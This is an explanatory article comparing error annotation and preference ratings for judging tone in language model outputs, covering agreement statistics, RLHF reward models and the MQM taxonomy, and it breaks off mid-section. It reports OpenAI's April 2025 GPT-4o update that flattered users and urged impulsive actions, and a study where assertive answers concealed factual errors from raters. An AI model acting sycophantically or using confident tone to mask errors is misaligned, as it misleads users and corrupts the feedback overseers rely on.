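# Measuring tone and pragmatic appropriateness in model outputs: error annotation and preference ratings compared

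## Tone, register and fitness for purpose, and how agreement about them is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write customer replies, summaries, letters and translations. Software can check some of this output, such as whether a sum is correct or a piece of code runs, but judging whether a reply suits its recipient is still largely left to people. There are two main ways to collect their judgments. Chatbot developers usually ask raters which of two answers they prefer, or ask for one overall score. In professional translation, trained annotators mark each fault in a text, name its type and grade its severity, a method called error annotation. Finding out which method gives more consistent judgments of politeness, formality and similar qualities requires first defining what the judges are assessing and how to measure their agreement.

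Suppose Sarah Hall writes to her bank to say that her mother has died and asks it to close her mother's account. The bank's chatbot replies, "Great news, Sarah! Your mum's account is now closed and £2,140 is on its way to you." The account is closed and the sum is correct, but no decent bank clerk would write so cheerfully to someone whose mother has died.

Tone is the attitude a text conveys towards its reader or subject. The reply's most obvious fault is its jubilant tone in response to a death. Register is the level and kind of language that suits a situation, including formality and forms of address. "Sarah" and "your mum" suit a message from a friend, while many banks would write "Ms Hall" and "your mother". Some languages force the choice, so a reply in German would have to call her either *du* or *Sie*. Fitness for purpose is how well a text does its job for its intended readers. If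 Ms Hall is settling the estate, she probably needs a closing date and a reference number, and the reply contains neither. Pragmatic appropriateness is the wider term for whether what a text says, and how it says it, suits the situation, the reader and the purpose. It includes tone, register and fitness for purpose, which can fail separately. For example, a reply with perfect condolences but no reference number has the right tone but is still unfit for its purpose.

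None of these faults is visible in the words alone. In nearly the same message to a customer who has just merged two savings accounts, "Great news, Sarah!" is harmless, perhaps even welcome. An annotator can describe a tone without knowing much about the reader, but cannot call it wrong. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to describe the tone of comments on the discussion site Reddit with a single adjective each, such as "flippant", "curt" or "condescending". The paper defines tone by what the writer is doing in making the remark, an idea from speech act theory, which treats utterances as actions. Even for this descriptive task, GPT-5 received the Reddit community, the month, and the headline and opening of the news story under discussion. Calling a comment "flippant" does not mean its tone is wrong, since a flippant comment may be just what a joke forum wants.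 To decide whether a tone is wrong, a judge needs a brief, which is a written statement of the text's readers, purpose and required style.

### Two kinds of judgment

In error annotation, the annotator highlights the faulty stretch of text (the span), picks an error type from a fixed list (the error taxonomy), and usually adds a severity. One annotator might highlight "Great news" as a major fault of tone and "mum's" as a minor fault of register. Each severity has a weight in penalty points, which is used to calculate a score. The main taxonomy and scoring framework in translation is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). In ESA (Error Span Annotation), a simpler related method, annotators mark only spans and severities, then enter the score themselves. An editor can see from the marks what to change, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and two annotators who dislike the same reply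 can still disagree about where the fault begins, what to call it and how much it matters.

A preference rating requires far less of the rater, who reads two replies and picks the better one, sometimes on a short scale from "A much better" to "B much better". For an overall score, the rater gives one reply a single number. Neither method needs a taxonomy, so a rater can react to a fault that no list anticipated. But both combine tone with accuracy, length and layout in a single judgment, and the known faults of preference ratings start there. If a rater prefers a rewritten reply to Ms Hall, the choice alone does not show whether the condolences or the reference number decided it.

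### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether the same text gets the same judgment from different people, or from one person at different times. Validity is whether a judgment measures what it is meant to measure. If a bank told its annotators to flag every exclamation mark as a fault of tone, they would agree almost perfectly but miss the coldness of a two-line reply to a bereaved customer. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and adds that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the material. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for good labels, because it doesn't show whether the scheme captures the right phenomenon.

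Most studies report only how often people agree with each other, not how consistent each person is, partly because the data are missing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that the large collections of preference ratings developers use for training seldom contain the same output rated twice by the same person. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of chatbot replies, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where choosing at random would give about 50%. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers kept only the "much better" judgments for testing models. The sample is small, but it suggests a rough ceiling on agreement between people, since two people are unlikely to agree with each other much more often than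 one person agrees with themselves.

Annotators who mark errors in tone must both locate a fault and name it, and they may not do both equally consistently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each segment. The expert did this three times per myth, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert's rounds matched at 0.47 to 0.73 on where segments began, but at only 0.17 to 0.29 on their labels. The expert had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the difference. However, a study of one expert reading ancient myths is weak evidence about how people annotate tone in settings such as customer service.

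### Five measures of agreement

Two annotators check 100 chatbot replies for tone errors. Each flags 10 replies, but both annotators flag only 2 of the same ones. The first annotator alone flags 8, the second alone flags another 8, and neither flags the remaining 82.

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two annotators made the same decision, which here is (2 + 82) / 100, or 84%. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the 82 replies that neither annotator flagged.

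Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The formula is κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators flagged at their usual rates but independently. Two people who each flag a tenth of the replies at random will both flag a reply 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so Pₑ is 0.82. With an observed agreement of 0.84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.11. The pair both flagged two replies, when random flagging would average one. For three or more annotators, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which pools everyone's flagging rates into one.

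Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement (Dₒ) with the disagreement expected by chance (Dₑ): α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ. Here the annotators disagree on 16% of replies, and two judgments drawn at random from all 200 would differ about 18.1% of the time, so alpha is about 0.12, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that researchers can use it with any number of annotators, with missing data, and with numerical scores, where a gap between 90 and 30 counts for more than one between 90 and 85. That last property is one reason Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, prefer it to correlation. If one annotator always scores 20 points below another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match.

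Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but corrects for chance agreement differently. It replaces Pₑ with γ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items flagged. With π at 0.1, γ is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) / 0.82, or about 0.80. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that annotators guess on only some items, as if tossing a coin, and are certain about the rest. A lopsided result, with very few flags, then suggests that they hardly guessed, so the correction should be small.

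F1 leaves out the replies that nobody flagged. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, which here is 2 × 2 / (10 + 10), or 0.20. Span F1 applies the same formula to highlighted stretches of text. The other measures are unsuitable there because nobody can count the stretches an annotator chose not to highlight. The value of span F1 depends heavily on what counts as a match. If one annotator highlights "Great news" and another highlights "Great news, Sarah!", exact matching counts this as no match. Almaghout and colleagues use a looser rule for span overlap, under which one shared character is enough. Counting shared characters instead gives the pair a score of 0.71.

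### What rare faults do to the numbers

So the same 100 pairs of decisions yield 84%, 0.11, 0.12, 0.80 and 0.20. Varying the example shows where the gaps come from.

| Replies each annotator flags, of 100 | Flags shared | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1 (chance level) | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2 | 84% | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
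| 10 | 7 | 94% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 42 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

With 10 flags each, the pair's percent agreement cannot fall below 80%, even if they never flag the same reply. With 50 flags each, the same 84% reflects substantial agreement. Faults of tone are likely to be rare in a competent model's replies, so most real studies would fall near the upper rows. Kappa also approaches F1 as the number of unflagged replies increases. With the same flags among 10,000 replies, percent agreement would be 99.8% and kappa about 0.20.

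Wen and colleagues encountered this when they validated their tone labels. Three expert annotators rated how well GPT-5's adjective fitted each of 207 Reddit comments, using four levels that the researchers merged into accept or reject. One annotator rejected 8 labels, another 9 and the third 10. Pairs of annotators agreed on 94.7% to 95.2% of the comments, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.380 and alpha 0.381, while AC1 was 0.944. The published counts imply that each pair shared only 3 or 4 rejections, which gives an F1 for rejections between about 0.35 and 0.44.

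Wen and colleagues regard the low kappa as an artefact of the imbalance. Their claim that the AC1 of 0.944 confirms exceptional stability is hard to accept, because annotators who rejected labels at random, at the same overall rate, would agree on about 92% of the comments and reach an AC1 of about 0.91. The real annotators did better than that, but by much less than 0.944 suggests. Their task was also easier than labelling tone from scratch, since they only had to decide whether a ready-made adjective was acceptable. The study is good evidence that people accept most of GPT-5's tone labels, but much weaker evidence that they agree on which ones are bad.

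Statisticians have argued over this for years. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term treats every rating as if the annotator had made it at random. It also quotes the reply of Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to reach on any measure when the subjects are very alike. On that view, a low kappa is not a paradox when almost all the replies are fine, because the annotators have little to tell apart and have not shown that they can do it. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that when both annotators flag at the same rate, γ is the amount of disagreement to expect from independent judgments, so AC1 rises as faults become rarer even if percent agreement stays the same. Their example, which mirrors the first row of the table, gives an AC1 of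 0.76 for two raters who disagree as much as they possibly can.

In some tasks, annotators should get credit for agreeing that a label doesn't apply. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, mention aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects. Nearly every box should stay empty, and two engineers who both leave a box empty after a proper look have meaningfully agreed. A bank that wants to know whether most of its replies are acceptable is in a similar position. If the bank wants to find the bad replies instead, reporting kappa or alpha together with F1 is less misleading. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, annotators who decided independently, applying a label 20% of the time, still averaged an AC1 of about 0.53, while the kappa-type coefficient stayed close to zero.

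Unused categories in a long taxonomy can inflate raw agreement and AC1. In a small worked example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators labelled bias in four news sentences from a list of 31 types, 20 of which nobody used. With the full list, raw agreement was 0.914 and AC1 was 0.903. With the unused types removed, the same annotations gave 0.758 and 0.646. The kappa-type coefficient was 0.232 in both cases. A translation agency could therefore raise its reported raw agreement or AC1 by adding fault types that never occur.

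### The 0.667 threshold

The customary thresholds for alpha come from Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised it. Values above 0.8 are satisfactory, and values above 0.667 allow tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues apply the lower threshold to agreement between translation annotators. In the example of the 100 replies, the annotators would need to share 7 flags out of 10 to reach it.

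This threshold probably does not suit judgments of tone. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) report in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* that Krippendorff called 0.667 the "lowest conceivable limit" but did not expect such guidelines to extend to translation data. They found an alpha of only 0.35 for a set of Japanese-English translations that, on inspection, agreed acceptably well. The dataset paper *Empathic Conversations* (2022), in which agreement on labels for empathy in dialogue falls below 0.667, attributes the popularity of fixed cut-offs to a wish for a simple system, despite repeated advice that they are unlikely to suit every study. Menzner and Leidner object to universal labels such as "good" and "poor" because the number of annotators and the rarity of a label limit how low a coefficient can go. Reasonable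 readers also differ about tone. One bereaved customer wants warmth from a bank while another wants only the form, so even excellent annotators may disagree about a reply that falls between the two, especially if the brief is vague.

An alpha of 0.2 is still a problem, because it means that one annotator's verdict on a reply is a poor guide to the next annotator's. But alpha describes single judgments, and an average over several annotators can be considerably steadier, which is why James points to measures of reliability for pooled ratings. A study with a modest alpha may rank two chatbots dependably and yet be no use for deciding whether to send the reply to Ms Hall.

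The choice of agreement measure matters most when comparing error annotation with preference ratings. A preference rating offers two options that are chosen about equally often, so guessing yields about 50% agreement, whereas guessing about rare faults can yield 82% or more. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), participants judged pairs of chatbot answers from an existing dataset. Alpha among them was 0.25, and they chose the same answer as the dataset's original annotator 59% of the time. Corrected for chance, with the two options equally likely, 59% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.18. That is higher than the 0.11 for the two annotators with 10 flags each, who agreed 84% of the time.

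## Overall preference ratings of chatbot answers

Developers collect preference ratings in several ways. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed two public datasets of answer pairs, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). Both answers in a pair respond to the same request. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair directly, could call a tie, and said whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores served as the preference. Chatbot users give a cruder signal when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer.

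For evaluation, developers count wins. They usually treat a new version of a model as an improvement if raters prefer it in clearly more than half of the comparisons. Training on the ratings takes an extra step, because nobody can hire enough people to judge every answer a model writes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices. It gives each answer a single number, the reward. Under the usual formula, which comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

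P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The developers then adjust the chatbot to write more answers with high rewards, so it picks up whatever raters tend to like, including qualities they never noticed they were rewarding.

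The formula also assumes that all raters share one underlying preference, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Suppose 70% of ratings favour a warm reply to Ms Hall over a formal one. The reward model would learn to score the warm reply about 0.85 higher, whether every rater chose warmth seven times out of ten or seven raters in ten always chose warmth and the other three always chose formality.

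### Ten error types against one score

By 2023 a single overall score had become the standard way to judge open-ended answers from language models. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested what such a score captures. They gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most written by four language models and the rest human-written reference texts. Crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked each of ten error types as present or absent: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, acting outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction.

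None of the ten criteria concerns tone or register, so the study can't show how well annotators mark faults of tone. The researchers had dropped criteria they found too subjective, such as ease of understanding. The study is still useful here because it shows how far tone can distort people's judgment of other things.

The researchers first estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, so a text with factual errors could still score well. Four error types had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts.

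The error annotators' agreement scores are weak evidence that they flagged the same texts. Gwet's AC1 ranges from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, but AC1 runs high when faults are rare. Two people who each flagged just under 16% of the texts at random would also reach 0.64, and two who each flagged 3% at random would reach 0.94.

In a more revealing check of the annotators' attention, some pairs included an answer that belonged to a different request. The instructions told annotators to look facts up, judge them regardless of the request, and pass a correct but irrelevant answer on both factual accuracy and self-contradiction. Annotators did mark the mismatched answers as irrelevant, and rightly reported no extra repetition or refusals, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions.

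Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly form an opinion of the whole answer, which then influences how they judge each error type. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It is a problem for error annotation as well as overall scores, at least when the annotators are crowdworkers with only written instructions. If people find more faults of every kind in a text they dislike, their error labels partly reflect their overall preference. The researchers thought that more precise instructions, examples and training might reduce the problem, but they didn't test this.

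Checking for errors also changed the overall scores. The error annotators scored each text after working through a list of errors, and their scores were more closely related to the listed errors than those of raters who never saw the list. Without the list, a model called Falcon ranked first and the human-written texts third out of five. With the list, another model, MPT, ranked first and the human texts last, although their average fell only from 3.62 to 3.50. ESA, the translation evaluation method in which annotators mark error spans before scoring, probably has a similar effect. That helps if the annotators are looking for the right faults, but a list that omits tone could draw their attention away from it.

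### How a confident tone hid factual errors

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the style of the answers. They generated 1,500 new answers, many with one of four instructions: to be authoritative and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use simple language. The raters saw only the answers. One group gave overall scores, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity from 1 to 5.

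Overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers acknowledge that these figures don't prove that a confident tone raises the score, since good answers may sound more confident. The third group's question was also labelled "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was. Few people would call a bad answer persuasive, so some of the 0.68 may come from the wording of the question.

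The results on factual errors are more convincing, because the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the reverse of the researchers' order. They trusted the assertive answers most, although those contained the most errors. Cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers also missed more misrepresentations of the request when the answer was assertive, but complex language had little effect on how many factual errors they reported.

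The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard. The researchers knew what they were testing, and 300 answers across five styles is only about 60 per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly seven answers. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers is too large to dismiss on those grounds. In a bank's chatbot, such annotators would be more likely to miss a wrong closing date for Ms Hall's mother's account in a brisk, confident reply than in a hesitant one.

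If raters reward confidence, training on their ratings should produce more of it. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for this. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. However, the two models differed in other ways, and two of the three authors worked at Cohere. All the models in the study are long obsolete, but there is no obvious reason why people would have become less susceptible to a confident tone.

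### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's preference testing failed to stop a harmful change in a chatbot's manner. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

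In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post, on May 2, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

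Before launching the update, OpenAI ran it through its standard test sets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before launch. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' subjective impressions and the good results from users, and it went with the users, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

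The user ratings may well have been reliable. If most people enjoy a flattering answer, a second A/B test would probably have given the same result, and a larger one would only have made it more precise. But the ratings lacked validity, because a click records how one answer struck one person at the time, while the harm from constant agreement can build up over many conversations.

The testers noticed something that the other measures missed, but they were not doing error annotation. By OpenAI's account, they had impressions but did not mark spans or grade faults in a way that could be compared with the A/B results. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well, so the episode doesn't show how accurate they are.

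OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates before release, and add tests for sycophancy. The sycophancy tests are a small step towards an error taxonomy, because they give reviewers a named fault to look for.

### Asking the same rater twice

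Preference ratings can also be unreliable because the rater had no firm preference. In the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated 68.0% of their choices and seemed more likely to repeat strong preferences than weak ones. They chose the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

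Conditions favoured consistency because the participants were judging answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. However, a second rating of "about the same" seems to have counted as a change, so some inconsistencies may be preferences that disappeared rather than reversed. The numbers are also small. Seventeen out of 29 is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 74%, so the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance.

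People may be more consistent when they describe two answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some of the pairs again with the answers in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases (66.7%) for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating one of five ratings is harder than choosing the same answer twice, so the result for overall similarity suggests more consistency than the 68.0% for preferences. Error annotation might share this advantage, because marking a fault of tone also involves describing a text. But similarity is much simpler to judge than tone, and 24 repeats is a very small sample.

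### Agreement about style

Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared agreement on style with agreement on content in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*. GPT-4o wrote two texts for each request, one with samples of an author's writing to imitate and one without. Three annotators judged 396 pairs. Their raw agreement was 0.779 on which text better covered the request, 0.641 on which was closer to the author's style, and 0.400 on which they would use for their own response. A month later the same annotators judged 129 of the pairs again, and the figures were 0.736, 0.615 and 0.385.

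The last question comes closest to an overall preference, and it produced the least agreement. The gap between content and style is harder to interpret. The annotators often answered that both texts were equally good, and picked one outright in only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 pairs. Two people who each answered "both" at random 80% of the time would agree on at least 64% of pairs, which is about the level of agreement on style. The two texts also came from the same model and the same request, so their content was often nearly identical and "both" was the obvious answer. The style question was about likeness to a given author, not whether a reader finds the style pleasant or suitable. The study is therefore only weak evidence that people agree less about style than content.

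*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) found almost perfect agreement about tone under one condition and almost none under another. Six graduate students compared answers to programming questions on behalf of an imaginary user, either a novice who wanted clear, detailed explanations or an advanced developer who wanted short, technical answers. These descriptions worked much like a brief. The students ignored correctness, judged seven qualities separately, and then chose the better answer overall or called a tie.

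| Average agreement between two annotators | Ordinary prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of tone and style | 97.8% (kappa 0.94) | 23.3% (kappa −0.10) |
| Overall preference | 94.4% (kappa 0.80) | 40.0% (kappa −0.17) |

The ordinary prompts came straight from standard programming tests. For the personalised prompts, a language model rewrote the same tasks to include the user's circumstances and wishes. Agreement on the ordinary prompts was high for tone but only 48.7% for clarity.

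The study had just 32 items, eight of them personalised. All six students judged two of the items, and those two account for about half of the comparisons between annotators. The researchers had also removed items with very long answers and items on which AI judges disagreed too much, so the figures for ordinary prompts describe fairly easy cases. They still show that people can agree about tone when they know who the reader is and the answers differ clearly.

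The collapse in agreement on personalised prompts is harder to explain. These prompts produced longer answers, and the students admitted to skimming some of the long ones. They also found it hard to judge on behalf of someone whose technical wishes they did not fully share or understand. Itzhak and colleagues call the personalised results inconclusive. Fatigue could account for much of the disagreement, in which case the figures are weak evidence of differences in taste.

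### Noise or taste

If one rater prefers a warm reply and another a formal one, one of them may have judged carelessly, or they may want different things. Zhang and colleagues argue that differences in taste are the more common cause. Raters favoured opposite answers, at least one of them strongly, in about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length came up in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and outright errors in 14% and 24%. Overall, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague request.

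Their list of causes has no entry for tone. The closest entry is disagreement over two ways of declining a request, which came up in 20% of the MultiPref sample. Such disagreement is often about manner. For instance, one refusal might apologise while another lectures the user.

However, the researchers inferred these causes from the texts, and their labels agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Even where two answers differed visibly in length, the raters may not have held stable, opposing views about length, and they might have chosen differently a few days later.

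Retests can help separate the two explanations. Suppose each rater has a settled preference for every pair but picks the preferred answer only 80% of the time. A rater will then make the same choice twice in 68% of cases, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such raters will also agree in 68% of cases if they share tastes, and in 32% if their tastes are opposite. If agreement between people falls clearly below the retest rate, they probably have different tastes.

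In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, participants chose the same answer as an earlier annotator 59% of the time. If they were as inconsistent as the ten people in the retest, they shared the earlier annotator's taste on three-quarters of the pairs. Inconsistency alone would then explain 32 of the 41 percentage points of disagreement, leaving 9 for differences in taste. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different people and different texts, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference in taste could be inconsistency.

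A rater who answers consistently may still be judging the wrong thing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would answer the same way on a retest, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste, though clearer instructions might remove it. The paper also describes people who have no preference, for instance between two routine greetings, and answer only because the task requires it. These problems can change results. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from datasets of this kind, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

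The right remedy for disagreement between raters depends on its cause. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison has one true answer. Its method estimates that answer from the ratings, estimates each rater's reliability from how often they match it, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. This works well when raters answer carelessly. But if one in five raters consistently prefers a formal tone in replies to bereaved customers, the method will tend to classify those raters as unreliable and give their ratings less weight.

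Standard reward models can also hide such disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings to score each answer separately, then compared its scores for the two answers in a pair. The scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the winner, and still differed by 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. The researchers propose predicting the whole spread of ratings instead, to distinguish divisive answers from popular ones.

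How much raters disagree also depends on the kind of choice. *CleanRM* (2026) observes that feedback tends to be consistent when one answer breaks an explicit instruction and more variable when the choice is between practical help and empathy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that people may want a cautious answer when safety is at stake but dislike the same caution in casual conversation.

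For a bank, whether a rater's preference counts as a mistake depends largely on the brief. A rater who prefers a reply without a reference number has missed a fault if the brief requires one. But when the brief doesn't specify how warm a condolence should be, two careful raters can disagree without either being wrong. The bank can then choose a house style or let customers choose. OpenAI moved towards letting users choose after the GPT-4o episode, promising them more control because "a single default can't capture every preference".

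## The MQM error taxonomy and its severity weights

Companies that buy translations were counting errors well before anyone rated chatbots. In 1997, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler set up a task force to measure the quality of translated service information, such as repair instructions. The Society of Automotive Engineers published the resulting method in 2001 as SAE J2450. Annotators look for seven types of error: wrong terms, faulty syntax, omissions, faulty word structure or agreement, misspellings, faulty punctuation and miscellaneous errors. Each error is major or minor and carries a fixed number of points. The score is the total number of points divided by the number of words in the source text. None of the seven types covers tone or register. This matters little for repair instructions, but an annotator who used J2450 on the bank's reply to Ms Hall could only file "Great news" under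 miscellaneous.

Translation scholars had already developed ways to judge what J2450 left out, and *Evaluation Briefs* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. Juliane House, whose model dates from 1977, compares the registers of the original and the translation by field (roughly, the subject), tenor (the relationship between the participants) and mode (the medium). Tenor comes closest to tone, but a change of tenor isn't always a fault. House distinguishes translations that keep the original's foreign character, such as a version of an ancient Greek poem, from those that should read like local originals, such as advertisements. The translator of an advertisement may have to change its manner because local customers expect a different one.

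Functionalist scholars judge a translation mainly by how well it serves its purpose. This requires a brief, which Christiane Nord described as covering the readers, the time and place of reading, the medium and the reason for the text. In 2008 Sonia Colina built a rating form on similar principles. Raters choose the description that best fits the translation under each of four headings (linguistic form, functional adequacy, meaning and specialised content), and the choices convert into numbers. Raters agreed well, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to the separate headings. Colina had also trained all the raters, which may explain some of the agreement.

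MQM combines error counting with the functionalists' brief. O'Brien (2012), in *Towards a Dynamic Quality Evaluation Model for Translation*, reported growing dissatisfaction with error lists that could not adapt to new kinds of text and situation. Melby and Lommel (2013) proposed that a good translation has the accuracy and fluency required "for the audience and purpose" and meets whatever else the parties have agreed. An EU-funded project released MQM, based on this definition, in 2014. Machine translation researchers adopted it widely from 2021, when a Google study found experts' error annotations more trustworthy than crowdworkers' ratings.

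### From the brief to a pass mark

*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, MQM 2.0. An organisation begins with the brief, which MQM calls the specification. The rest of the process depends on it because W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines an error as a "violation of a rule of good writing or good translation according to specifications". (W3C, which develops web standards, hosts a volunteer group on MQM.) Yet Liu and colleagues observe that researchers who compare translation systems often don't tell annotators who the readers are. They propose an "evaluation brief" that would state, for example, whether a medical text is for health workers or the general public.

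The organisation then chooses its error types. MQM offers more than 100, arranged under seven headings: accuracy, terminology, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions (such as date formats), audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Most users need only a small selection, and they can give some types more weight than others. A law firm might count accuracy errors more heavily than style errors, while a marketing department might do the opposite.

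Annotators need training before their marks are comparable. In LocEssentials' training project *TQE-2026-1*, they all annotate the same material in rounds. After each round, the organisers separately measure agreement on whether there is an error, where it begins and ends, its category, its subcategory and its impact. They use the results to prepare the next round.

For each error, the annotator highlights a span, picks a type and grades the severity. Lommel and colleagues define severity by the effect on the reader. Many machine translation researchers use a shorter scheme, published by Google in 2021, with quite different definitions. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025) reprints these definitions.

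| Severity | MQM 2.0 default points | MQM 2.0 definition | Google's research definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | A purely subjective opinion |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is | A smaller imperfection |
| Major | 5 | Serious effect on use or understanding, or an error in a prominent place | An actual translation or grammatical error |
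| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | (no such level) |

The severity of a tone error depends on which definitions the annotator uses. Under MQM 2.0, an annotator could reasonably rate "Great news" as major, or even critical if the bank fears for its reputation. Under the research definitions, the phrase can only be minor or neutral because it is neither a translation error nor a grammatical one.

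Google's instructions can also leave faults of tone unrecorded. Annotators mark at most the five most severe errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence or two. If one span has several errors, they mark only the most severe. If errors are equally severe, they choose the category listed first, and accuracy and fluency are both listed before style. As *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) explains, researchers then add up the penalties for each segment, with weights that depend mainly on severity.

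In industry, the calculation also takes account of length:

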